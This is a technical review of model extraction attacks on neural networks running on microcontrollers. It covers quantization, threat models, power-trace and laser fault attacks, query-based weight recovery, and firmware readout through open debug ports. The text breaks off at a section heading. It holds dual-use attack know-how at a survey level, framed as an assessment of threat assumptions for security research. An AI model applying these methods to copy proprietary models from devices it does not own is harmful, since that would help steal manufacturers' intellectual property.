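# Model extraction attacks on neural networks in microcontrollers: what an adversary can do, and under which assumptions

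## The device, the model on it and what counts as extraction

In a model extraction attack, an adversary builds a copy of a trained machine-learning model without having its files. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from models that companies rent out over the internet. The adversary sends queries to a server, collects the answers and uses them to train a *substitute model* that behaves like the original, called the *victim model*. The victim model can also be inside a product. For example, a doorbell camera may detect people with a neural network that runs on a cheap chip in the device. Whoever buys the doorbell owns that chip and can query the model for hours, open the case, and measure or disturb the chip while it runs.

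The chip is often a microcontroller, a small computer on one piece of silicon with a processor, memory and connections for sensors. Most published neural networks for microcontrollers run on Arm's 32-bit Cortex-M processors, according to *From Compression to Deployment* (2026).

### Memory on a microcontroller

A microcontroller has flash, which holds the program and keeps its contents when the power is off, and SRAM, a smaller working memory that loses them. Unlike a phone or laptop, it typically has no DRAM, a large working memory on separate chips. *Neural networks on microcontrollers* (2019) explains that a network's weights are stored in flash and its activations, the intermediate values that each layer computes for the current input, in SRAM. The weights do not change after training, so the developer compiles them into the program as constants. A developer could also copy the weights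 to SRAM, but *MicroNets* (2020) found that this gained only about 1% in speed and took up space that the activations need.

This layout stores every weight at a fixed address in one memory, on the same chip as the code that uses it, so an attacker can find the whole model in one place. However, the attacker cannot tap the wires between processor and memory, because those wires stay inside the chip unless the product adds external storage such as an SD card.

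The sizes are small. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026, from a 2022 conference) measured five standard applications on the first four boards below. The fifth row is a larger chip from a current survey, *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026).

| Chip or board | Clock | SRAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
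| Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense | 64 MHz | 256 KB | 1 MB |
| STM32L476RG | 80 MHz | 128 KB | 1 MB |
| SparkFun Edge | 96 MHz | 384 KB | 1 MB |
| STM32F746ZG | 216 MHz | 320 KB | 1 MB |
| STM32H743 | 480 MHz | 512 KB | 2 MB |

The five models ranged from 18.7 KB, for recognizing two spoken wake words, to 300.6 KB, for detecting a person in a picture. Each fits in 1 MB of flash. SRAM is the tighter limit. Zhang and colleagues could not run the person detector on the STM32L476RG because it needed more working memory than the chip's 128 KB. Some chips cost about a tenth as much or less. *From Compression to Deployment* uses one with 16 KB of flash, 512 bytes of SRAM and no hardware multiplier, which makes it much more limited than the Cortex-M boards in the table.

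### Weights as 8-bit integers

Training normally produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Before deployment the developer usually *quantizes* the network, which means rounding those numbers to 8-bit integers between −128 and 127. This cuts the storage to a quarter and lets the chip work in integer arithmetic. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, used the rounding rule of NNoM, an open-source library for running networks on microcontrollers:

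$$x_{int}=\mathrm{round}\left(x\cdot 2^{\,7-dec}\right),\qquad dec=\left\lceil \log_2\left(\max|X|\right)\right\rceil$$

Here *X* is the set of weights in a layer and *x* is one of them. The second formula gives the smallest power of two that is at least as large as the largest absolute value among the layer's weights. The first scales each weight so that this power of two would map to 128, then rounds the result.

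If the largest weight in a layer is 0.99, its base-2 logarithm is about −0.014, which rounds up to 0, so *dec* = 0 and the multiplier is 2⁷ = 128. A weight of 0.977 becomes 0.977 × 128 = 125.06, and the chip stores 125. That represents 125/128 = 0.9766, a rounding error of about 0.0004. A single weight of 1.01 would raise *dec* to 1 and halve the multiplier to 64, so every weight in the layer would be rounded more coarsely. The same 0.977 would then be stored as 63.

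In memory, 125 is stored in two's complement as the bit pattern 01111101. The leading bit counts −128 and the remaining seven count 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the ones add up to 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 125. The pattern for −125 is 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1. The leading bit is called the *most significant bit* (MSB) and carries the sign. Flipping it changes the value more than flipping any other bit. Turning the leading 0 of 125 into a 1 gives −3, while turning the other 0 into a 1 gives 127.

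The power-of-two rule comes from CMSIS-NN, Arm's library of neural-network routines. Lai, Suda and Chandra (2018), in *CMSIS-NN*, explain that some Cortex-M chips have no floating-point unit, and that a processor can multiply or divide by a power of two just by shifting bits. Their image classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.3% to 79.9%.

Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* also represents weights as two's-complement integers, but recovers the real value as (integer − zero point) × scale, where the scale need not be a power of two. An adversary who has the integers from a LiteRT model still needs those scales to recover the real weights. Under the NNoM rule, the adversary instead needs a single small whole number per layer, and there are few candidates to try.

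Some research code quantizes only the stored weights and then computes in full precision. Hector and colleagues object that real deployments also quantize the activations and output scores. This matters for attacks because an 8-bit score rounds away a change in the sixth decimal place that a full-precision score can reveal.

### What the device returns

A classifier computes one number per class and normalizes them, usually with the softmax function, so that they add up to a fixed total. The firmware determines whether anyone outside the chip sees those numbers.

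The least an adversary can get from the output is one bit per query. In *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), the adversary watches a "detect" pin that goes high when the network finds a person. A *hard label* gives only the predicted class, which is at most 3.3 bits for ten classes. *Prediction scores* give much more. In NNoM they are integers from 0 to 127, and Hector and colleagues print two examples for a ten-class network. In one, the last class has 127 and the other nine have 0. In the other, the last class has 110, two more have 13 and 4, and the rest have 0. Both produce the same hard label, so an adversary who sees only labels cannot tell the confident answer from the less confident one. In Google's LiteRT specification (*LiteRT 8 位量化规范*, the Chinese edition), softmax scores can range from −128 to 127 in steps of 1/256, about twice as fine as in NNoM.

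Huckelberry and colleagues say that real hardware of this class rarely exposes scores. That sounds plausible, since a doorbell, for example, doesn't need to output a score for every class, but they don't report how many products expose them. Hector and colleagues assume that the device does expose scores, and that the adversary is *grey-box*, meaning they also know the architecture and hold a small share of the training data.

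An adversary with physical possession of the device can also use side channels and fault injection. A *side channel* is information that leaks through the chip's power use, electromagnetic emission or timing. *Fault injection* means disturbing the chip while it runs, for instance with a voltage drop or a laser pulse, so that it computes with a wrong value or skips an instruction. Hector and colleagues rely on the *bit-set* fault, which turns a 0 into a 1 and leaves a 1 unchanged.

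### Two example networks

Hector and colleagues tested their attack on two small networks. In the MLP (multilayer perceptron), every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer. It recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. The CNN (convolutional neural network) slides small filters across the image, and sorts the 60,000 colour images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes such as cats and trucks. Neither network has bias terms, so an attacker has only the weights below, the architecture and the scaling to steal.

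| | MLP (MNIST) | CNN (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 128 neurons: 100,352 weights | 32 filters: 2,400 weights |
| Layer 2 | 64 neurons: 8,192 | 32 filters: 25,600 |
| Layer 3 | 10 neurons: 640 | 64 filters: 51,200 |
| Layer 4 | none | 10 neurons: 10,240 |
| Total | 109,184 | 89,440 |
| Victim's accuracy | 94.94% | 79.4% |

At one byte per weight, each network fills roughly a tenth of a 1 MB flash. The CNN follows the classifier that Lai and colleagues built for CMSIS-NN, but with a different pooling step (pooling shrinks the image between layers). The original needed 87 KB for weights and 55 KB for activations, and took 99.1 milliseconds per image on a Cortex-M7 at 216 MHz. At that rate, a device on a bench can process about 36,000 images an hour, which allows many queries over a weekend but far fewer than a server could answer.

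### Four goals

"Copying the model" can mean several things, and it is hard to judge a claim that an attack succeeded without knowing which is meant. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) set out the distinctions that the microcontroller literature has adopted, in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Here, *O(x)* denotes the victim model's scores on an input *x*, and *Ô(x)* denotes the copy's.

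- Task accuracy: the copy is right as often as the victim. The measure is the probability that the top class of *Ô(x)* is the true label.
- Fidelity: the copy predicts what the victim predicts, mistakes included. The measure is the share of inputs on which *Ô(x)* and *O(x)* have the same top class.
- Functional equivalence: *Ô(x)* = *O(x)* for every possible input, scores and all.
- Identical weights: the copy has the same architecture and the same number in every position.

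Suppose the victim classifies ten test pictures and gets only the last two wrong. One copy gets only the first two wrong. Both models have an accuracy of 80%, but they disagree on four pictures, so the copy's fidelity is 60%. A second copy repeats all ten predictions, including both mistakes, so its fidelity on this set is 100%. It is still not functionally equivalent, because its outputs can differ from the victim's. For one picture, the victim outputs 110 for "cat" and 17 for "dog", while this copy outputs 90 and 37. A third copy has the victim's weights, but with two neurons in a hidden layer swapped, along with all their connections. It is functionally equivalent because it gives the same outputs as the victim on every input, although its weights are in different positions.

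Accuracy and fidelity also differ in measured results. Huckelberry and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 84.3% accuracy, and their substitute reached 84.4%. Its fidelity was 83.8%, so the two models disagreed on about one picture in six. On a person-detection task, their best copy had a fidelity of 82.1% but an accuracy of only 72.0%, compared with the victim's 85.6%.

The neuron swap is also why queries alone cannot yield identical weights. In the MLP, the 128 neurons of the first layer and the 64 of the second can stand in any order, which gives more than 10³⁰⁰ arrangements with exactly the same outputs. Jagielski and colleagues add that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the outputs unchanged. On a microcontroller, 8-bit rounding prevents most such rescalings but not the reordering.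 *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on fault attacks, restates the impossibility with the qualification "fault-free", which matters because someone who reads the flash, or learns its bits one by one through faults, gets the weights in their stored order.

Functional equivalence is hard to verify as well as to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known, even when both sets of weights are available. This is presumably one reason why attack papers report fidelity on a test set. It also matters which network the copy is compared with. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, point out that a quantized network on a chip is not equivalent to the network its developers trained, so an attacker can extract at most the 8-bit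 version from the device.

Hector and colleagues use "fidelity objective" for the wider aim of getting architecture and parameters as close as possible to the victim's, but the fidelity figures they report are still the share of identical predictions.

### Why copy a model at all

Jagielski and colleagues name two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's performance without paying for it, so the copy only needs to be accurate on the task. The computing cost of training a network with 89,440 weights is trivial. The thief saves instead on collecting the data and finding an architecture that works, which Jagielski and colleagues say often cost more than training. If a manufacturer spent a year recording faulty pumps, the network trained on those recordings is worth stealing even if it is small.

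Reconnaissance prepares for another attack, most often one using *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that make a model misclassify them. The efficient methods for computing those changes need the model's weights, so the adversary computes them on the substitute and tries them on the victim. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a sticker that hides a car from a parking-fee detector, though their own experiments altered only digital images. This second motive may be the stronger one in the literature. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that about a third of the papers on attacking on-device models concern adversarial attacks and about a quarter concern the theft of intellectual property, but these proportions reflect researchers' interests and are weak evidence of what criminals do.

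An adversary with this second aim needs fidelity more than accuracy, because a perturbation that fools the copy will also fool the victim only if the victim's boundaries between classes are in similar places. How much fidelity the adversary needs is less clear. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that 82 to 84% is enough, but with copies of nearly the same fidelity, the best attack in their results cut the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points and the person detector's by only 12.7.

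## Stating the adversary, and testing the grey-box assumptions

Whether someone can copy the model in a microcontroller depends on the adversary. A *threat model* states what the adversary wants, knows, can access and can do. Joud and colleagues call it a compulsory step and divide theirs into three parts: the attack surface, the adversary's goal, and the adversary's capacity and knowledge. They exclude any influence on training or deployment, so their adversary starts from a finished product.

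Three parts are too coarse for comparing attacks on real devices. Seven entries work better:

- Goal: accuracy, fidelity, functional equivalence or identical weights, and what the copy is for.
- Knowledge: what the adversary knows beforehand about the architecture, the number format and the training data.
- Input access: whether the adversary can feed the network arbitrary numbers or only what the sensor can register. Anyone can hold a photograph in front of a doorbell, but setting every pixel exactly means taking the camera's place on the wires.
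- Output access: a pin, a label, scores, or the raw numbers before normalization.
- Queries: how many the attack needs.
- Equipment: anything from a laptop to a laser bench.
- Time: hours with the target, counted separately from hours with a *clone device*, a second chip of the same type on which the adversary practises.

An adversary who bought the product can easily spend hours with it, but if the device is mounted on a stranger's wall, access time may be the tightest limit on the attack.

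Papers also differ on how closely a clone must match the victim's device. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, describe attacks with a profiling phase, in which the adversary first records how the device behaves under known conditions. This requires an exact copy of the system, full knowledge of how the network runs on it, and control of its inputs, which an outsider will rarely have. Hector and colleagues' adversary uses the clone only to learn how the flash memory is laid out. Simple read and write routines can reveal this without the victim's program, so a bare chip from an electronics distributor should be enough.

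### Five adversaries

Hector et al. and Huckelberry et al. both target microcontrollers. *DeepSteal*, which Hector et al. name as their main reference, targets a computer with an Intel i5 processor. It obtains weight bits through rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of DRAM so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A microcontroller keeps its weights in flash, where rowhammer does not work. *SNIFF* is about products made by transfer learning, in which the developer takes a public network, freezes every layer except the last, and trains a new last layer on private data.

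The fifth adversary uses queries alone and solves for the weights mathematically. Nearly all such exact attacks assumed a known architecture until September 2026, when two papers dropped the assumption. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen et al., 2026) covers fully connected networks, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) covers CNNs.

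The table's DeepSteal column follows Hector and colleagues' description, and its last column follows Liu and colleagues. A dash means that the entry plays no part in the attack or that the description does not specify it.

| | Hector and colleagues | Huckelberry and colleagues | DeepSteal | *SNIFF* | Exact attack by query (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fidelity, by way of the weights | Adversarial examples that fool the victim | Fidelity, by way of the weights | Exact weights of the last layer, for unlicensed copies | Functional equivalence |
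| Knowledge of the model | Architecture | 8-bit quantization | Architecture | Everything except the last layer's weights | Input and output sizes, ReLU activations |
| Data | Under 10% of the training set | Unlabelled samples from the same domain | Under 10% of the training set | Any known inputs | None |
| Input access | Any input the network accepts | Digital signals in place of the sensor | – | Known inputs | Any real numbers |
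| Output access | 8-bit scores | Hard label | – | Scores | Raw scores or hard label, computed in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Queries | Unlimited | 50,000 | – | Two runs per weight in the last layer | About 1.5 million for a small CNN |
| Equipment | Laser, or another source of bit-set or bit-reset faults | A second microcontroller that imitates the sensor | A program that can hammer the victim's DRAM | A fault injector that flips a chosen sign bit, and a probe for timing | A computer |
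| Time with the target | One run per bit and per attack input | 0.5 to 3.4 hours | 12 days on average, for the MSBs | – | Set by the queries |
| Clone device | Chip of the same type | None | – | A few legally bought copies | None |

The data row understates how much data one adversary has. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an attacker who holds some unlabelled samples from the right domain, but in their CIFAR-10 experiment those samples were all 50,000 images in the victim's training set. Hector and colleagues' adversary sounds better informed but holds only 8% of that set, with labels.

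The adversary in a laboratory experiment can also have more knowledge or access than the threat model assumes. Most of Hector and colleagues' results come from simulations. In their first trial with a real laser, on a two-layer MLP in a Cortex-M3, they had full knowledge of the model and a trigger signal that marked when the chip loaded the targeted weight. An outsider has no such signal, and Hector and colleagues leave finding that moment through a side channel to future work. For now, their adversary needs to know more than the architecture.

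### Two meanings of "grey-box"

Huckelberry and colleagues take their definition of "grey-box" from a 2024 study by Costa and Pinto of attacks on quantized networks. In that study, a grey-box attack receives the device's confidence scores for each query, while a black-box attack receives only the predicted class. Hector and colleagues instead use "grey-box" for an adversary who knows the architecture and has a small share of the training data before the attack starts.

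An adversary can be grey-box in one sense and not in another. If an adversary has identified the public network in a doorbell and collected some suitable pictures, but can only watch the doorbell's "detect" pin, they have what Hector and colleagues mean by grey-box knowledge. Costa and Pinto would call the same adversary's attack black-box. Shen and colleagues' adversary reads the raw output but knows nothing about the hidden layers, which makes it grey-box in Costa and Pinto's sense but not in Hector and colleagues'. Shen and colleagues themselves describe the interaction as black-box. Méndez Real and Salvador use "grey-box" more loosely, for any partial knowledge of the model, including its weights.

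The difference matters when someone compares results. The grey-box attacks in Huckelberry and colleagues' comparison search for adversarial examples directly on the victim and never build a copy, so their figures are not evidence about Hector and colleagues' grey-box extraction. From here on, this report uses "grey-box" in Hector and colleagues' sense and treats access to scores as a separate assumption, although their attack relies on both.

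### Reused public networks

Hector and colleagues defend the known architecture in one sentence. In some cases, they say, it is already known, easy to guess, or recoverable beforehand with another attack. (Reading the firmware would also reveal it, but would usually reveal the weights too, and then nobody needs a laser.)

The argument for treating the architecture as "already known" is that developers reuse public networks. An obvious source is MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite of small models and datasets that Huckelberry and colleagues describe as the industry standard. Both of their victim models come from it. One is a customized version of ResNet-v1 for CIFAR-10. The other, MobileNetV1-0.25, decides whether a picture contains a person, and the 0.25 means that each layer keeps a quarter of its channels. A company that needs a person detector could train MobileNetV1-0.25 on its own pictures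 and ship it without changing the architecture, and an adversary would then find the complete list of layers online.

It is unclear how often companies do this. Engineers use benchmarks to compare hardware, so a benchmark's popularity doesn't show that products contain its networks. The attack literature doesn't show this either, because researchers mostly attack public networks, which are the ones they can get. Hector and colleagues' CNN, for example, is a common reference model for microcontrollers.

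A developer may also reuse only part of a public design. An adversary who knows that a product contains a version of MobileNetV1 still has to find the width setting, the image size and any changes the developer made. Or the developer may have used software to search for a network that fits the chip, as *MicroNets* did. The resulting network matches no public list of layers unless somebody publishes it.

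*SNIFF* assumes a stronger form of reuse, in which the adversary also takes the frozen layers' weights from the public model. The paper names AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception V3 as typical starting points. None of them fits on the boards in the previous section, which have 1 or 2 MB of flash. ResNet-50, for example, has about 25 million weights. This assumption could still hold for a small public network.

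### Narrowing by memory and time

The claim that the architecture is "easy to guess" has somewhat better support. Joud and colleagues point out that the task hints at the type of network, since a vision product probably contains a convolutional one. The chip's memory limits the network's size, because 1 MB of flash holds at most about a million 8-bit weights. An adversary can also roughly estimate the number of multiplications from the inference time, since they make up most of the computation.

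A calculation shows that the chip's memory and the total running time are not enough to distinguish Hector and colleagues' CNN, which has 32, 32 and 64 filters, from an otherwise identical network with 40, 24 and 80. The original's first layer applies 2,400 weights at each of 32 × 32 positions, which makes 2.46 million multiplications, and the whole network has 89,440 weights and needs 12.30 million multiplications. The altered network has 87,800 weights, about 2% fewer, and also needs 12.30 million multiplications.

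Other sizes and depths would add many more candidates. The adversary can favour multiples of 8, because people who design networks by hand prefer them, but that doesn't rule out 40, 24 or 80. A network found by automated search may have layers of any size.

Timing each layer separately would distinguish the two networks, because the first layer needs 25% more multiplications with 40 filters than with 32.

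### Reading layers from a power trace

A chip's power use changes with the operation it is performing, so a recording of power use over time, called a *trace*, shows the structure of the program. *Leaky Nets* (2021) placed a 10-ohm resistor between the power supply and the chip's supply pin and measured the current with an oscilloscope. On an ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller, the traces had distinct peaks for multiplication, addition and ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A probe held close to the chip can pick up similar patterns from its electromagnetic emission.

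The adversary then counts the multiplications in the trace. In a plain implementation of a fully connected layer, the chip computes one neuron at a time, with one multiplication per input followed by the activation function. Hector and colleagues' MLP would appear as 128 blocks of 784 multiplications (one per pixel), then 64 blocks of 128, then 10 blocks of 64. The number of blocks gives the layer's width, and the number of multiplications in each block gives the width of the previous layer. Specialists call this *simple power analysis* because it only requires a person to look at one or a few traces.

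*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that recognized convolutional layers by repeating patterns with characteristic peaks, then estimated filter size and stride (the number of pixels the filter moves at each step) from execution times. The attack was on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits that do many calculations at once. According to the survey, this parallelism makes layers harder to count. A Cortex-M processor works mostly in sequence, so it ought to be an easier target.

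*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) makes the most ambitious claim for microcontrollers. It reports recovering the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, the activation functions and the weights of MLPs on an 8-bit AVR chip and a Cortex-M3. The adversary needs the measurements and some known inputs and outputs, but no training data. The attack identifies activation functions by how their computation time varies with the input. Functions such as the sigmoid require exponentiation and division, which take longer for some inputs than for others, and the pattern differs between functions.

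*SNIFF* illustrates the same method with an electromagnetic trace from a Cortex-M3 running an MLP with layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons. Each layer stood out in the trace, and a close-up of one neuron showed 20 separate multiplications followed by the activation function. This is good evidence that the structure is visible, but it comes from one well-chosen trace, and the researchers knew the layer sizes before they looked. Measuring a success rate would require traces from many networks, read by someone who has not seen the designs.

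Xiang and colleagues automated the reading by training a classifier to recognize architectures from traces. Joud and colleagues list this attack among those on microcontrollers. Such a classifier chooses among the architectures in its training data, so it could confirm that a product contains a known reference network, but it can't identify a customized one missing from that data.

Deployment tools often make traces harder to read by fusing operators, which merges several steps into one. In an 8-bit network, for example, the convolution code can set negative results to zero as it stores them, so no separate ReLU step appears between the layers. An optimized library may also perform more than one multiplication per instruction, so the peaks no longer match the multiplications one to one. *Leaky Nets* warns that other activity on the chip, from interrupt controllers, serial interfaces and data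 converters, may also significantly affect power use, and a doorbell with a camera and a radio has plenty of such activity. To compensate, the paper suggests combining power and electromagnetic measurements.

A defence that protects a network's weights can leave its layer sizes exposed. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tests a defence that randomizes the order of the multiplications within a neuron. The number of neurons per layer was visible to the naked eye both with and without the defence, which was not designed to conceal it.

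An adversary who can aim a laser at single bits can add a resistor and an oscilloscope at little extra expense, and needs a side channel anyway to time the faults. Hector and colleagues' assumption of a known architecture therefore seems fair for a plain implementation of a small network. The assumption is less certain for a network found by architecture search that uses fused operators, and someone would have to show that it holds for such a network.

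### Architecture from queries alone

Liu and colleagues recover the architecture without touching the chip. Their method relies on a property of ReLU networks. Over most small regions of the input space, the output changes in proportion to the input. The slope changes only where the input to some neuron passes through zero, and exact attacks search for these *critical points*. At a critical point *x*, the adversary compares the outputs *F* a small step *δ* to either side:

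$$H(x;\delta)=F(x+\delta)+F(x-\delta)-2F(x)$$

The result is generally nonzero at a critical point and zero elsewhere, because there the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other. Repeating the measurement with steps in many directions gives a system of equations whose solution is that neuron's weights, up to a common factor.

In the first convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so the adversary recovers a zero for every weight outside that patch. The positions of the nonzero weights reveal the architecture. If they fill a 5 × 5 square, the layer has 5 × 5 filters. The smallest distance between two such squares is the stride. Squares cut off by the edge of the image show that the layer pads its input with zeros, and the number of distinct weight patterns is the number of filters. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each window,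 creates additional points where two values tie, and these reveal the size of the window. The adversary works through the network this way, layer by layer.

Shen and colleagues find the width of a fully connected layer by guessing. They start at one neuron and count upwards, running part of the attack at each guess. If the guess is too high, the weight vectors they recover for the next layer end in zeros, one for each neuron that doesn't exist. With 64 real neurons and a guess of 70, each vector would end in six zeros.

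Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every model they tested, but the models were small. Two, taken from earlier attacks, had two convolutional layers each, and a third had three convolutional layers with only one, two and three filters. Recovering the architecture and weights of one of the two-layer models took about 1.46 million queries, about 214,000 of them for the architecture. At 36,000 images an hour, the rate worked out in the previous section for a Cortex-M7, a patient owner of the microcontroller could make the architecture queries in about six hours and all 1.46 million in less than two days.

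Limited precision is the obstacle, because Liu and colleagues assume that the adversary can submit any real numbers and that the network computes in 64-bit floating point. Suppose that a neuron contributes 0.3 times its value to the output, and that the adversary moves its input by 0.01 in each direction from zero. The three outputs are 0.500, 0.500 and 0.503. The formula gives 0.003, and dividing by 0.01 returns the 0.3. A chip that reports its output in steps of 1/128 would give 0.500 all three times, so the formula would give zero and the adversary would miss the neuron. Larger steps don't help much, because they cross the critical points of other neurons. Rounding inside an 8-bit network also adds jumps unrelated to ReLU.

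The inputs are coarse too, since a camera interface accepts only whole-numbered pixel values. The hard-label version of the attack does not use the coarse scores, but it has to locate points on the boundary between two classes very precisely, and it makes the same assumptions about inputs and arithmetic.

Shen and colleagues conclude that hiding the architecture would not be a promising way to protect a model if attacks like theirs are feasible. This is convincing for a full-precision model behind a server, but it does not apply to an 8-bit model on a microcontroller. The September 2026 results therefore do not support Hector and colleagues' assumption, for which the power trace remains the better argument.

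### What a wrong guess costs

The cost of guessing the architecture wrongly depends on what the attack does with the guess.

An adversary who trains a substitute on the victim's answers loses little fidelity by choosing the wrong architecture family. Huckelberry and colleagues tried two substitutes on each victim, a MobileNetV1 and a ResNet-50. The MobileNetV1 substitutes, which are the copies from the previous section, reached 83.8% fidelity on the CIFAR-10 victim, a ResNet, and 82.1% on the person detector, a MobileNet. The ResNet-50 substitutes reached 82.7% and 79.4% on the same victims. The wrong family therefore lowered fidelity by 2.7 percentage points on the person detector and did not lower it on the CIFAR-10 victim. Even the substitutes from the right family did not have the victim's exact layers.

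Most exact attacks fail if the adversary doesn't know the width of every layer. As Shen and colleagues explain, the adversary collects candidate weight vectors, sorts them into clusters and keeps the largest ones, one for each neuron in the layer. The smaller clusters belong to deeper layers. Without the number of neurons, the adversary doesn't know how many clusters to keep, and every later step goes wrong.

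Hector and colleagues' attack lies in between. The faults it injects reveal bits at particular places in the flash memory, and the architecture determines which weight each bit belongs to. The first layer of their CNN has 32 filters of size 5 × 5 over three colour channels, or 2,400 weights. An adversary who assumed 3 × 3 filters would expect 864 and would assign the rest of that layer's weights to the second layer. Training would then push the substitute towards the wrong values.

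This mistake looks repairable, though Hector and colleagues did not test a repair. The collected bits don't depend on which architecture the adversary assumes, so the adversary could try candidate architectures on an ordinary computer and keep the one that trains well, with no further laser shots. If that works, the adversary needs only a short list that contains the right architecture. The calculation with 32, 32 and 64 filters suggests that memory and total time would leave a long list, and that layer times from a trace would shorten it a great deal.

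### Where 4,000 labelled images come from

The second half of the grey-box assumption is about data. Hector and colleagues assume the adversary has 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is 4,000 labelled images, or about 400 per class. The adversary needs these images only to train the substitute. A search procedure that starts with random noise generates the inputs for the fault attack.

Hector and colleagues justify assuming limited access to training data by saying that it corresponds to real applications for which no public benchmark exists. This explains why an adversary would not have the whole training set, but not how they would get any of it. If no public data exists and the manufacturer keeps its recordings private, the natural assumption is that the adversary has 0% of the training data.

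Labelling is the smaller difficulty. At five seconds an image, one person could label 4,000 pictures of cats and trucks in under six hours. The adversary can also feed the images to the victim and use its predictions as labels, which takes about seven minutes at 36,000 images an hour. Huckelberry and colleagues label their data this way. Some of these labels will be wrong, but an adversary who wants fidelity would like to copy the victim's errors anyway. The approach is even more useful for signals that only a specialist can interpret, because the stolen device's predictions replace the specialist's labels. Hector and colleagues trained on the true labels, so how well their attack works with the victim's labels is an open question.

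How hard it is to collect the examples depends much more on the task. For person detection it is easy. Huckelberry and colleagues note that an attacker who targets a doorbell can take pictures from well-known public datasets, and the one they used, Visual Wake Words, has about 100,000 training images. The adversary can also record with a similar camera. The sensor on Huckelberry and colleagues' test boards delivers up to 30 frames a second, so it can record 4,000 frames in little more than two minutes, but those frames would be nearly identical and far less useful than 4,000 different scenes.

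Photographs from a public collection resemble the training data, but they differ from a doorbell camera's view in angle, lens and lighting. Hector and colleagues gave their adversary part of the victim's actual training set, so its images were of the same kind and in the same format. Their experiments therefore don't show how much these differences would weaken the attack.

The faulty-pump network from the previous section is a harder case. Suppose it recognizes five kinds of fault. Anyone who owns a pump can record thousands of examples of normal running in an afternoon, but recording a cracked bearing requires a pump with a cracked bearing. The adversary would also need recordings of the other four faults, preferably each from several machines, and would have to repeat a good part of the manufacturer's effort to get them. Querying the device doesn't help, because it only labels recordings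 the adversary already has.

The amount of public data varies between medical signals. Researchers have published large collections of electrocardiograms, so an adversary who attacks a heart monitor could start from those. Public data is likely to be scarcer for a wearable that has an unusual sensor or detects a rare condition, which makes it more like the pump.

The assumption that the adversary can find 4,000 examples fits theft badly and reconnaissance much better. A thief gains most from a model whose data was hard to get, and will struggle to find examples for the same reason. Where examples are easy to find, as in person detection, a thief could train a comparable network without the device. In reconnaissance, somebody who wants to hide from a particular doorbell can download the pictures but still needs a copy of that doorbell's model, because another person detector may have different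 weaknesses.

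## Whether the model can simply be read out

An adversary who can read a microcontroller's flash gets every weight without sending the device a single query. An assessor should therefore check this route before any other. The answer depends on how the manufacturer left the product, and five states cover most cases:

- Debug port open. Engineers load and test firmware through a debug port, usually JTAG or SWD (Serial Wire Debug). If the manufacturer leaves it open, a commercial programmer can copy the whole flash.
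- Update file unencrypted. Anyone can download the firmware and open it, so the adversary doesn't even need the device.
- External flash unprotected. The program or the model sits in a separate memory chip, which the adversary reads directly.
- Readout protection on. A setting in the chip blocks outside reading of the flash.
- Encrypted storage. The memory holds only encrypted data, and the key stays inside the microcontroller.

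A product can be in several of these states at once, and it is only as safe as the weakest of them. For example, locking the chip achieves little if the manufacturer's website offers the same firmware as an unencrypted download.

### The firmware survey

In *Breaking all the things*, Vasile, Oswald and Chothia (2019) surveyed how people had extracted the firmware of 24 products. They analysed 15 themselves and took the other nine from a public collection of device hacks.

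| Route to the firmware | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serial port (UART) | 11 | 45.8% |
| Reading the flash chip directly | 7 | 29.2% |
| Software, such as update files | 5 | 20.8% |
| JTAG | 3 | 12.5% |
| Other debug interfaces | 3 | 12.5% |

The rows add up to more than 24 because some products had more than one weak point.

Vasile and colleagues chose the nine outside cases because a hardware method was known to work on them, so the 45.8% does not estimate how many products on the market are open. Most of the 24 devices are also small computers that run Linux or Android from external flash, among them Amazon's Echo speakers, a Chromecast, a network drive and a refrigerator. On such a device, the serial port often gives access to a command line with full rights, from which anyone can copy the files. This was true of the survey's Smart-I video doorbell, whose 8 MB flash chip held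 a compressed but unencrypted image.

The product that most resembles a single-chip device is the central unit of a Yale home alarm, built around a Freescale MK60 microcontroller. Its serial port printed debug messages and accepted no input, but the complete firmware was extracted through its unlocked JTAG port. This pattern is probably more typical of microcontrollers, since firmware without an operating system usually has no command line to log in to. An open debug port matters more on such devices than an open serial port, but three JTAG cases are too few to estimate how common open debug ports are.

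Secure boot does not keep firmware secret. On the Echo Plus, each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next, which stopped Vasile and colleagues from running a modified kernel, but they could still copy the entire contents of the device's memory chip.

### The record of readout protection

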